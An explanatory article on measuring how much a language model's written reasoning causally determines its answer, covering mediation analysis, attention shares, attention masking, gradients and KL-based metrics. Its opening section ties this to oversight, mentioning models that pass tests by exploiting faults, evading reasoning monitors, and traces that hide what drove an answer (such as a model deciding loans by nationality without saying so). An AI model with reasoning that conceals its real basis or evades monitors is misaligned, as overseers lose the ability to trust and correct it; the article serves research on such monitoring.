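# Measuring how much written reasoning steers a language model's answer

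## What it means for written reasoning to steer an answer

Many large language models write out their reasoning before they give an answer. Researchers call this text the reasoning trace, or the chain of thought. It covers everything the model writes between the prompt (the question and any instructions) and the final answer. The trace usually looks like the working behind the answer, with sums set down line by line and remarks on which options to reject. A model may compute its answer from the trace, or it may reach the answer from the prompt alone and write the trace without relying on it. The finished transcript can be the same in both cases, so researchers have to experiment. They change the trace, or prevent the model from using it when answering, and record what happens to the answer.

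The practical reason to measure how much written reasoning steers an answer is oversight. People monitor models partly by reading their reasoning, for example to catch a model that passes a test by exploiting a fault in it. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, ties the safety of advanced systems to auditing them before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. If the written reasoning had no bearing on the answer, a monitor who reads it learns little about where the answer came from. But when a model cannot do a task without written reasoning, it struggles to evade monitoring unless it has significant help, Emmons and colleagues argue, as *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports.

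Influence is how much the answer changes when an experimenter changes the trace and leaves everything else alone. Faithfulness is how accurately the trace reports what determined the answer. A trace can have a lot of influence and little faithfulness. In the loan-approval experiment of *Do models say what they learn?*, for example, the model learned to decide by attributes such as nationality but rarely named them. The literature does not always distinguish the two terms. Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, use "faithfulness" for how reliably a model uses its reasoning steps to reach a correct answer, which is closer to influence.

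### Tokens, attention and activations

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it processes all the tokens so far, assigns a probability to every possible next token, and adds one token to the text. It then repeats this on the longer text. The model generates both the trace and the answer this way, so when it starts the answer, its input includes the trace as well as the prompt.

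A written trace may help a model compute its answer, because each pass through the network runs through a fixed number of layers. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue that a single pass is therefore poorly suited to any search whose length depends on the problem, since it cannot choose each step based on the previous one and stop when the search succeeds. Writing gets around this limit by recording partial results that the next pass can build on. They cite an idealised analysis by Merrill and Sabharwal in which a transformer (the usual design for language models) that may write $t(n)$ tokens on an input of length $n$ can simulate any computation of $t(n)$ steps. This result does not establish whether a given model used its trace on a given question, and a single pass may be enough for an easy question.

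The model draws on earlier tokens through attention. In the form that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) sets out, attention works with queries, keys and values, each of them a list of numbers. Roughly, the query at the current token represents what to look for, the key at an earlier token represents what that token offers, and the value is what gets passed along. For current token $i$ and earlier token $j$, the model multiplies the query $q_i$ and the key $k_j$ entry by entry and adds up the products. It divides this score by the square root of the key's length $d_k$, then applies the softmax function, which turns the scores into shares that sum to one:

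$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The share $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight. If three tokens have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output $o_i$ is the sum of the values $v_j$, each multiplied by its weight. In a language model, the sums run only over the current token and those before it. The outputs at trace tokens can therefore depend on the prompt, and the outputs at answer tokens can depend on both the prompt and the trace.

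Each layer contains many such units side by side, called attention heads. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. *Beyond tokens* (2026) uses "activation" for any intermediate output of a part of the network and "hidden state" for the output of a complete layer block at one token. The model also stores the keys and values of past tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again.

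### Two paths from prompt to answer

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) describes two paths from the prompt (P) to the answer (A). In the first, P → C → A, the prompt shapes the trace (C), which shapes the answer. The second, P → A, bypasses the trace. Both paths are available because the answer tokens can attend directly to the prompt as well as to the trace.

Statisticians use causal mediation analysis to divide an effect between two such paths. *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* (Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart, 2020) explains the method with a college preparation programme that may work partly by raising students' self-awareness. An imaginary student, Bo, would have a readiness score of 4 without the programme and 9 with it, so the total effect is 5. If Bo attended but had the same self-awareness as without the programme, the score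 would be 7. The rise from 4 to 7 is the direct effect, and the rise from 7 to 9 is the indirect effect, which passes through self-awareness.

For a language model, take an original prompt $p_0$ and a changed prompt $p_1$, perhaps the same question with a hint added. Let $C(p)$ be the trace that the model writes after prompt $p$. Let $Y(p, c)$ be a number that describes the answer when trace $c$ follows prompt $p$, such as the probability of the hinted option. With $E$ for the average over questions:

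$$\text{Total} = E[Y(p_1, C(p_1))] - E[Y(p_0, C(p_0))]$$

$$\text{Direct} = E[Y(p_1, C(p_0))] - E[Y(p_0, C(p_0))]$$

$$\text{Indirect} = E[Y(p_1, C(p_1))] - E[Y(p_1, C(p_0))]$$

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect because the mixed term $Y(p_1, C(p_0))$ cancels. Nobody can observe that term for Bo, but a researcher can easily produce it for a language model by pasting the old trace after the new prompt and reading off the probabilities. However, the model may have been very unlikely to write that combination itself.

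Some invented numbers show a complication. Each cell gives the probability of the hinted option.

| | Trace written without the hint | Trace written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Prompt with the hint | 0.30 | 0.90 |

The total effect is 0.80. By the formulas above, the direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.60. A researcher who changes the trace first and the prompt second gets 0.40 for each. Both calculations are sound, and they disagree because the hint and the trace strengthen each other. Nguyen and colleagues think this disagreement shows that the original question assumes the total consists of two effects that do not interact, and they do not consider it a defect of the method.

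Published figures often follow another convention. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, measure both effects from the same starting point, the prompt and trace without the hint. For the table's values, this convention gives a direct effect of 0.20 and an indirect effect of 0.40, leaving a quarter of the total in neither effect. Paul and colleagues also measure from a common starting point. Their two numbers can be compared with each other, but neither is a share of the total.

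Paul and colleagues were early to apply this scheme to written reasoning. One of their questions is whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and the altered version replaces Vulcan with Neptune. To measure the indirect effect, they kept the Vulcan question and supplied the reasoning about Neptune, which concludes that the two gods share similar roles. To measure the direct effect, they altered the question and kept the Vulcan reasoning. On StrategyQA, a set of such questions, replacing GPT-4's reasoning lowered accuracy by 40.0 points and replacing the question lowered it by 22.2. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, replacing the reasoning lowered accuracy by 21.0 points and replacing the question lowered it by 30.0. The balance also varies between models. Zaman and Srivastava added a hint attributed to a Stanford professor and found that the direct effect was larger in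 gemma-3-4b-it on two of three question sets, while the indirect effect was larger in Llama-3-8B-Instruct on two. A single figure for how much language models use their reasoning would not show these differences between question sets and models.

### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

Jia and colleagues also name three properties a trace must have if the answer is to come from it. They build metrics for these properties from entropies, attention masks and gradients.

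A trace is sufficient when it determines the answer. Sufficiency is measured by the conditional entropy $H(A \mid C)$, the uncertainty about the answer that remains after seeing only the trace. It is zero if the trace fixes the answer and one bit if it leaves two equally likely candidates. A trace is complete when the prompt gives no further information about the answer. In that case the conditional mutual information $I(P; A \mid C)$, which is how much seeing the prompt as well would reduce the remaining uncertainty, should be near zero. A trace is necessary when changing it changes the answer. Sufficiency and completeness describe which prompts, traces and answers occur together, so a researcher can in principle estimate them from a large collection of transcripts, but testing necessity requires intervening on the trace to see whether the answer changes.

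Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of France. The model writes two lines of reasoning that end in Paris, then answers Paris. It gives the same answer when the lines are deleted, so the trace is unnecessary, though it is sufficient and complete. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) reports real cases like this, in which plausible reasoning text had almost no specific influence on the answer.

Suppose a trace narrows four options to two, and the model then picks between them at random. The trace is necessary, because editing it to favour the other two options changes the answer. It is also complete, because the prompt doesn't help predict the random pick. But it is not sufficient, because one bit of uncertainty about the answer remains.

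A trace can also be necessary without meeting either of the other two criteria. Suppose it calculates the subtotal of an order, and the answer adds a delivery charge that varies from order to order and appears only in the prompt. Changing the subtotal changes the answer, but nobody can work out the final amount from the trace alone, and the prompt supplies the missing charge.

Under the formulas as they stand, a trace that fixes the answer exactly is also complete, so Jia and colleagues are not quite right to call the three properties logically independent. The mutual information $I(P; A \mid C) = H(A \mid C) - H(A \mid P, C)$ can never exceed $H(A \mid C)$, which is zero when the trace fixes the answer. In practice, a trace can score as sufficient without being complete, because Jia and colleagues estimate sufficiency with a separate reference model that sees only the trace. Suppose the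 trace works its way to 12, but the prompt contains a hint of 15 and the original model answers 15. The reference model will be confident of 12, so the trace scores as sufficient although the answer came from the prompt.

Completeness can also miss a shortcut past the trace. Traces often begin by restating the question. If a trace repeats the whole prompt, including the hint, the prompt adds no information beyond the trace, so $I(P; A \mid C)$ is zero even when the model draws on the hint in the prompt directly as it writes the answer. A low value therefore does not rule out a shortcut, though a high value is evidence of one.

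### The same words with different activations

The graph treats C as a single thing, but inside the model a trace exists both as words and as the activations the model computes at those words. These activations depend on all the preceding text, including the prompt. Attention mixes values from the prompt into the hidden state at each trace token, and from the second layer onwards the token's keys and values derive from that mixture. If a researcher changes the prompt and pastes in the same trace word for word, the answer tokens attend to different keys and values at the trace's positions.

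A model's activations can hold different conclusions at the same words. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, gave models a rule that allows cancelling an order only while its status is pending, followed by a status field and further text. Changing the status to "shipped" should turn the decision from cancel to deny. When Li updated the keys and values at the status field alone, the model still decided by the old status. In Llama-3.1-8B, this update recovered −0.028 of the change in decision, where 1 is the whole change. Recomputing the later tokens, whose text was identical throughout, recovered all of it. The model had already stored a conclusion in the activations at those tokens, disproportionately at punctuation and line breaks. These tokens were part of a prompt, however, not reasoning the model had written. When an 8-billion-parameter model wrote out reasoning before deciding,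 updating the field alone was enough, because the model read the field again while it reasoned.

Brauer and colleagues put meaningless dots, instead of words, between the question and the answer. They used questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93. They paired questions that shared the number to add but differed in the fact to recall, then moved the cached keys and values at the dots from one run into the other. Both runs had the same hundred dots at those positions, so no difference in wording there can explain the effect of the transfer. The answer to the other question rose from about 96th to about 11th place among the model's candidates, and in 13% of pairs the model gave that answer. Most transfers made the other answer more likely without changing the one the model gave.

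Activations can also be more informative than the text. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) found in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* that single hidden states from a wrong piece of reasoning could lead a model to the right answer. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* that activations identify the important steps of a trace better than its words do.

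"Holding the trace fixed" therefore means different things in different experiments. Pasting the old words after a new prompt fixes the words but lets their activations change. Reusing the cached keys and values from the old run fixes both, so the new prompt can affect the answer only where the answer tokens attend to it directly. Blocking the answer tokens from attending to the prompt closes that route, but the trace tokens have already attended to the prompt and still pass on information from it. The direct effects that Paul and colleagues and Zaman and Srivastava report come from pasted words, so they include any effect the new prompt had on the answer through the trace tokens' activations.

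## Measuring attention from the answer to the reasoning

An answer token can draw on the trace only through attention, because no other part of a transformer moves information from one token to another. Attention weights are therefore an obvious place to look for signs that a model uses its trace. The model already computes these weights, so researchers only have to save them.

### Attention shares

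Researchers first divide the text into segments: the prompt, the trace and the answer. They usually count the very first token separately, because it often draws a lot of weight whatever the text is about. For one answer token and one attention head, they add up the weights on all the tokens in a segment. They then average this sum over the answer tokens, the heads and the layers. With $L$ layers, $H$ heads in each layer and $|A|$ answer tokens, the share of segment $S$ is

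$$\text{Share}(S) = \frac{1}{LH}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A}\sum_{j \in S}\alpha_{ij}^{(\ell,h)}$$

The shares of all the segments add up to one.

A segment can receive a large share of attention just because it is long. Suppose the last answer token can attend to 1,000 tokens, 800 of them in the trace. The table gives invented weights for two heads and omits the separate first token for simplicity.

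| Segment | Tokens | Head A: share | Head A: per token | Head B: share | Head B: per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 100 | 0.10 | 0.0010 | 0.30 | 0.0030 |
| Trace | 800 | 0.80 | 0.0010 | 0.60 | 0.00075 |
| Answer | 100 | 0.10 | 0.0010 | 0.10 | 0.0010 |

Head A spreads its weight evenly over all tokens, so the trace gets 80% of the weight only because it contains 80% of the tokens. If the trace were only 100 tokens long, its share would drop to a third. Head B gives the trace twice the prompt's share, but it gives an average prompt token four times the weight of an average trace token. Dividing each segment's share by its number of tokens shows this difference. To compare texts of different lengths, a researcher can also multiply the per-token figure by the total number of tokens, so that even attention scores 1. Head B then scores 3 for the prompt and 0.75 for the trace. Because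 the per-token figure is an average, it can hide a single heavily weighted sentence in a long trace.

In *From Reasoning to Answer*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) computed attention shares for three distilled DeepSeek R1 models, smaller models trained to reason in the style of the full R1. They used 100 samples per model from each of two datasets, MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and WildBench (varied questions from real users). In all three models, the answer tokens gave substantial weight to the trace, but more to the answer itself. The first token also received noticeable weight, the query and instructions relatively little, and the markers around the trace almost none. The trace's share varied more from sample to sample on WildBench than on MATH-500.

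These are total shares, not corrected for length. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the query may score low because it is short and far from the answer. The trace's large share is also hard to interpret, because a trace usually has many more tokens than a query.

### Heads that follow the trace

An average over all heads can hide a few that behave differently, so Zhang and colleagues also ranked individual heads by the weight they gave to the trace. Most of the top ten in each model were in the middle layers: 8 to 16 in R1-Llama-8B, 14 to 22 in R1-Qwen-7B and 12 to 20 in R1-Qwen-1.5B. Zhang and colleagues called these reasoning-focus heads. Some heads in early layers also gave the trace a large share of their weight, but they spread it almost evenly over earlier tokens, like head A in the table. The researchers attributed these heads' high scores to the length of the trace.

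For one reasoning-focus head per model, Zhang and colleagues plotted which trace tokens each answer token attended to. Early answer tokens attended to the start of the trace and later ones to later parts, which made a diagonal line on the plot. The line often ended near a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", where the model began checking its work or trying another method. Some plots had several parallel lines, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as the head following more than one solution at once. However, an answer often retells the trace's solution in the same order, so a head that matched similar passages could produce a diagonal even if the answer didn't depend on those passages.

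They also used a reasoning-focus head to look for the source of a mistake. R1-Qwen-1.5B had to simplify $4(3r^3 + 5r - 6) - 6(2r^3 - r^2 + 4r)$ into the form $Ar^2 + Br + C$. The correct answer is $6r^2 - 4r - 24$, but the model wrote "C is 0" in its trace and answered $6r^2 - 4r$. Averaged over all heads, the attention from "C is 0" went mostly to nearby words. But head 2 in layer 16 gave about five times as much weight as the average head to an earlier remark that $0r^3$ is just 0 and can be ignored. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model confused the cancelled cubic term with the constant.

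The trace also suggests a simpler explanation. The model had already dropped the −24 when it combined the terms and wrote $6r^2 - 4r$, and reading $C$ off that expression gives 0. Zhang and colleagues point out that the same head also attended to the correct −24. The attention map helps find candidate causes, but it isn't enough to choose between them.

### Self-reading in right and wrong answers

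Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, reduced this forward movement to one number per answer token. Let $P_{ij}$ be the weight from answer token $i$ to trace token $j$, and let $T$ be the number of trace tokens. They rescale the weights on the trace so that they add up to one, then take the average position:

$$\tilde{P}_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} P_{ik} + \varepsilon}, \qquad y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{T} \frac{j}{T}\,\tilde{P}_{ij}$$

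The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The result $y_i$, the attention centroid, is near 0 when the weight falls at the start of the trace and near 1 when it falls at the end. For example, if a trace has four tokens with weights 0.02, 0.02, 0.06 and 0.10, the rescaled weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and the centroid is 0.80. Weights three times as large would give the same centroid, because it measures where in the trace the attention goes but not how much goes there.

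Chen and colleagues studied the middle-to-late layers of three small reasoning models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In correct solutions, the centroid moved steadily forward as the model wrote its answer. Attention also kept returning to key steps in the trace, such as the constraints of the problem, the plan and the conclusion. The researchers call this combination benign self-reading. In most wrong solutions, attention was scattered and the centroid did not move forward.

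Three people then judged whether 200 randomly chosen solutions from R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed the benign pattern, and a solution counted only if all three agreed. The pattern appeared in 159 of the 171 correct solutions they agreed on and in 3 of the 26 wrong ones. In a second sample of 50 correct and 50 wrong solutions, it appeared in 48 of the correct ones and 4 of the wrong ones.

Chen and colleagues take the pattern as a sign that the model is certain of its solution. The quality of the trace could also explain the link with correctness, because a clear, orderly trace makes both a correct answer and a tidy attention plot more likely. In one unusual case, the trace alternated between 22 and 35 cubes and ended on 35, the correct result. The answer that followed was wrong, and its attention moved around the trace without progressing forward.

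To test whether encouraging the pattern helps, Chen and colleagues scored solutions by the movement of the centroid and by the weight on steps that another language model had labelled good or bad. They selected correct solutions with high scores and wrong solutions with low scores, and calculated the difference between the two groups' average activations. They then steered models by adding this difference to their activations as they wrote. On three sets of mathematics problems, this raised accuracy by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points over the unsteered models. Ordinary steering, which uses randomly selected correct and wrong solutions, produced part of that rise, and selecting solutions by score raised accuracy 0.6 to 1.4 points above ordinary steering. When they steered R1-Distill-Llama-8B only while it wrote the answer, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 85.8% to 86.6%.

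These gains show that the self-reading score is useful for choosing examples. They are weaker evidence that attention caused the improvement, because the two groups also differed in correctness and the added activations can affect much more than attention.

### A few steps draw most of the weight

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *FROST*, added up the attention weight on each reasoning step from the marker that closes the trace. For the one GSM8K question they plotted, a few steps drew much of the weight in the later layers of Phi-4-Reasoning, and many drew almost none. *FROST* treats low-weight steps as waste. Luo and colleagues retrained the model with a softmax that adds 1 to the denominator, which lets a head's weights add up to less than one. On GSM8K, the average output fell from 1,018 tokens to 154, while accuracy rose from 92.4% to 93.1%. The retrained model can evidently answer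 with much shorter traces, but it writes different traces from the original model, so the result doesn't establish that the low-weight steps in the original traces had no influence. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may occasionally remove an important step that has low weight.

*Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) reports that answers attend less to the middle of the reasoning trace than to its beginning and end. In addition to measuring attention weights, the researchers removed and replaced segments of the trace.

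Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, looked for attention heads that concentrate on particular sentences. They measured attention from later sentences in the trace, whereas Zhang and colleagues had measured it from the answer. For each head, they averaged the attention weights between every pair of sentences, then calculated how much weight each sentence received from sentences at least four places later. They ranked the heads by the kurtosis of these scores, which is high when a few values are far above the rest, and the top-ranked heads are the receiver heads.

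In 20 traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, receiver heads gave most weight to sentences that made plans, expressed doubt or checked earlier work, and little to sentences that carried out calculations. Heads that ranked high on half of the problems also tended to rank high on the other half, with a correlation of 0.67.

Bogdan and colleagues compared these scores with a causal measure, in which they resampled the trace from a given sentence onwards and recorded how the later sentences changed. The average rank correlation was 0.22. Sentences that receive more attention tend to have more influence on what follows, but the tendency is too weak for one measure to substitute for the other.

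They also switched heads off. The intact model solved 64.1% of a set of problems. Switching off the 512 heads with the highest kurtosis, out of 1,920, lowered this to 27.7%, while switching off 512 mostly different heads from the same layers lowered it to 37.3%. Receiver heads therefore matter more than typical heads for solving these problems. Switching off 128 heads of either kind made no significant difference.

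### Why weight is not influence

A model can produce different results with almost the same attention. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) measured attention in a model instructed not to use a certain word. The word's mention in the instruction received an average weight of 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it failed.

One reason is that a head's output depends on the values as well as the weights. In the formula $o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, a weight of 0.6 on a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.06, while a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 2 contributes one of length 0.2. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposed measuring the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$, where $f(x_j)$ is the value after the head's output transformation. In tests on BERT, an earlier language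 model that fills in missing words, separator tokens, full stops and commas received large weights but contributed little because their vectors were short. For separators, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69.

Attention sinks are tokens that draw large weights regardless of their meaning. Softmax makes each head's weights add up to one, so even when no token holds useful information for a head, the weight has to go somewhere, often to the first token. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that, in five open-weight models, the first token's value vector was typically 3 to 10 times shorter than an ordinary one in the same head.

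Sinks can distort attention shares. If the first token takes 0.50 of the weight and the trace takes 0.30, the trace has 0.60 of what remains. Researchers can leave out the first token and rescale the other shares, but this doesn't correct for sinks elsewhere in the text. If the punctuation in a long trace behaves as it does in BERT, it will raise the trace's share while contributing little to the answer.

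Discarding every sink is also unsafe. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examines models that process images as well as text. In most of them, sinks took 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the output's length. Removing them from Qwen3-VL-8B left every answer on one test unchanged. The attention pattern looked the same in Gemma-4, but its sinks had values of ordinary size and the model depended on them.

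Vector length improves on weight alone, but it still measures only what one head adds at one layer. Contributions that point in opposing directions can partly cancel, and later layers may not use what remains.

A sentence's position in the text also affects the weights. Bogdan and colleagues give the example of a trace with two prominent sentences by sentence 20 and ten by sentence 100. Early on, the first two could each get half of a head's attention, but later all ten would have to share it. Late sentences have a different advantage, because they are closer on average to the sentences that follow them. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that these effects invalidated their results, but their only correction was to leave out nearby sentences.

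Finally, information may move between earlier tokens before the answer token attends to anything. According to *Echoes as Anchors* (2026), when models restated the question before solving it, the early answer tokens in correct solutions attended more to the restatement and less to the original question. The question could still determine the answer through the restatement. So the low attention weight on the query that Zhang and colleagues found does not mean the query had little influence.

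The same applies to the trace. If the first few answer tokens collect a result from the trace, later answer tokens can get it from those tokens, and the attention weight is then counted as attention within the answer. This may partly explain why Zhang and colleagues found more attention within the answer than to the trace. They did not treat the weights as proof of influence either, and went on to replace activations at reasoning tokens.

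### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were debating what attention weights can explain years before models wrote long reasoning traces. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied BiLSTM networks, which process a text in both directions and then combine its words through a single attention layer. They argued that if the weights explained a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and different weights should produce different predictions.

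Neither held consistently. On film reviews, attention had a rank correlation of about 0.37 with a gradient measure of how sensitive the prediction is to each word. The correlation was higher, about 0.65, in a simpler network that processed each word separately. In a BiLSTM, the state at each word contains information from the words around it, so the attention weight on one position may reflect information from several words.

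Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights directly and kept the rest of the network fixed. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised the word "waste", but Jain and Wallace found another set that emphasised "was" and led to the same prediction. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible for the prediction, so highlighting either would be misleading.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the substituted weights. A network learns its attention together with its other layers, so inserting weights by hand for one review does not produce a model that works that way. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation. Film reviews in this dataset average 179 words, and the network reduces each review to a single score, so it is unsurprising that many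 sets of weights give the same result.

They therefore trained complete networks to make similar predictions with different attention. The resulting attention patterns differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. To check whether the attention weights carried useful information, they supplied them to a simple network that handled each word separately. On film reviews, this network had an F1 score (maximum 1) of 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from the network trained to attend differently. But on a medical dataset about anaemia, the alternative weights did just as well, scoring 0.932 compared with 0.931 for the originals.

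Wiegreffe and Pinter make a good case that learned weights are not arbitrary. But a measure of influence has to capture how much the prediction would change if a word were different, and a weight can identify a relevant word without indicating that. Serrano and Smith came closer to testing this in 2019 by removing words and recording how soon the classification flipped. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that, in Serrano and Smith's work, attention weights combined with their gradients predicted a word's importance better than the weights alone.

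## Blocking attention paths and taking gradients

An attention weight measures how much one token draws on another, but not how much the answer depends on that connection. Researchers can test this by blocking the attention and seeing how the answer changes. Another method leaves the model intact and uses gradients to calculate how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the prompt or the reasoning trace.

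### How a mask works

Language models already use a mask to stop each token from attending to later ones. An experimenter extends this mask to some of the earlier tokens. Let $s_{ij}$ be the score for current token $i$ and earlier token $j$, before the softmax turns scores into weights. To stop the answer $A$ from reading the prompt $P$, the experimenter sets

$$s_{ij} = -\infty \quad \text{for every } i \in A \text{ and } j \in P$$

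The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the softmax gives these tokens a weight of exactly zero and divides all the weight among the others. If three tokens have weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, blocking the first raises the other two to 0.73 and 0.27, about three times their original weights. The experimenter can instead block the tokens of $C$ to stop the answer from attending to the trace.

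The block has to cover every layer and every head. Blocking attention at one layer doesn't stop information that passed between the same two positions at an earlier layer, a limitation noted in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), which blocked attention to trace how models recall facts.

The experimenter also has to decide which parts of the prompt to hide. In multiple-choice tests, *CASE* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) hid the question but left the answer options visible, so that the model could match its reasoning to an option. In true-or-false tests, it left the statement to be judged visible. Hiding these parts too could make the model fail simply because it no longer had the options or the statement in view.

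### What the answer can still learn about the prompt

Even with the mask in place, prompt information can still reach the answer tokens through the keys and values of the trace tokens. For example, if the prompt contains a hint that the answer is 15 and the trace never mentions it, the activations at a full stop in the trace could still encode the hint and pass it to the answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the mask removes only the direct path from prompt to answer and leaves whatever the trace's activations have already encoded.

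Deleting the prompt and having the model reread the trace would remove the stored information. But the model would then answer from activations it never had while reasoning, so deletion tests what the words can do on their own. Wang and colleagues report better accuracy and faithfulness scores with masking than with deletion.

They also tried the mask on Llama-3.1-8B with no extra training. Accuracy went from 92.2% to 93.4% on ARC-Easy and from 86.2% to 84.4% on ARC-Challenge, two sets of school science questions. Direct attention from the answer tokens to the question therefore made little difference to accuracy. These figures don't establish whether the answers depended on the words of the trace or on information stored in its activations.

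In another test, they replaced the question, kept the old trace, and scored how much the answer changed on a scale from 0 to 1. On ARC-Easy, the score was 0.358 without the mask and 0.018 with it. The new question could still have influenced the answer through the activations of the pasted trace, but the low score with the mask suggests that it rarely did on these questions.

A mask can also create the dependence on the trace that it seems to reveal. When Wang and colleagues replaced the trace with dots, their score for the change in the answer was 0.042 without the mask and 0.610 with it. The masked model could read neither the question nor any reasoning, so it had little but the answer options to go on. The relevant figure for the original model, which could read the question, is therefore 0.042.

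### Two measures from masked runs

Jia and colleagues turn masked runs into measures of completeness and necessity. They use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions $p$ and $q$ over the same answers:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_a p(a) \ln \frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$$

It is zero when the distributions are the same and has no upper limit. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. The two measures are

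$$\text{KL-DE} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C) \parallel p(A \mid C)\big)$$

$$\text{KL-Nec} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(A \mid P, C) \parallel p(A \mid P)\big)$$

KL-DE (for direct effect) compares the model's usual answer distribution with the one it gives when its answer tokens can't attend to the prompt. A low value counts as a sign of completeness. KL-Nec makes the same comparison with the trace blocked instead of the prompt, and a high value counts as a sign of necessity.

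Suppose a question has two possible answers and the three runs give these invented probabilities:

| Answer tokens can read | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and trace | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Trace only | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Prompt only | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Then

$$\text{KL-DE} = 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.4} \approx 0.23$$

$$\text{KL-Nec} = 0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.3} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.7} \approx 0.79$$

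Hiding the trace moves the answer distribution further than hiding the prompt does, and it reverses which answer is more likely. The sizes of the two shifts are not shares of a total, so the trace does not account for 0.79 out of 1.02.

In the masked run, the answer depends on both the words of the trace and the prompt information stored at the trace tokens, though the notation $p(A \mid C)$ omits the stored information. KL-DE can therefore be close to zero even when a hint influenced the answer without appearing in the text.

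When researchers can't mask attention in the model they are studying, they can give its prompt, trace and answer to a second model and mask attention there. Jia and colleagues consider the second model's KL-DE a useful outside check, but they trust its KL-Nec less because if the second model can solve the problem from the prompt alone, hiding the trace changes little, even if the first model needed it.

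### Gradients

A gradient measures how fast an output changes as an input changes. Jia and colleagues start from the answer loss $\mathcal{L}_A$, which is low when the model gives the answer a high probability. For each token $t$, they calculate how strongly this loss responds to a small change in the token's embedding $\mathbf{e}_t$, the list of numbers that represents the token at the model's input:

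$$g_t = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_A}{\partial \mathbf{e}_t} \right\rVert_2$$

They then add up these values separately over the prompt, the trace and the answer. Call the three sums $G_P$, $G_C$ and $G_A$. The two measures are the prompt's and the trace's shares of the total:

$$\text{Grad-DE} = \frac{G_P}{G_P + G_C + G_A}, \qquad \text{Grad-Nec} = \frac{G_C}{G_P + G_C + G_A}$$

If the values add up to 2 over the prompt, 6 over the trace and 2 over the answer, Grad-DE is 0.2 and Grad-Nec is 0.6. A high Grad-DE counts as a sign of a shortcut from the prompt, and a high Grad-Nec as a sign that the answer depends on the trace.

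Like attention shares, these sums grow with the number of tokens, and the formulas don't correct for this. Grad-DE also includes more than the direct effect, because it takes the gradient without masking anything. A small change to a prompt token can therefore affect the answer both directly and through the activations at the trace tokens. KL-DE leaves that indirect route open in both of the runs it compares, so the two measures of completeness can disagree even when both are calculated correctly.

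### A test on hinted questions

To check their measures, Jia and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with hints added. They kept only the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Four other language models judged whether the trace acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B acknowledged it in 89.4% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Jia and colleagues reasoned that a good measure should rank Qwen3-8B as more faithful without using these judgements.

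The entropy measure of sufficiency, Grad-DE and Grad-Nec all separated the two models clearly and in the right order. KL-Nec also separated them clearly but put them in the wrong order, because hiding the trace changed Qwen3-8B's answers less than the other model's. Jia and colleagues conclude that KL-Nec is biased and is unreliable on its own.

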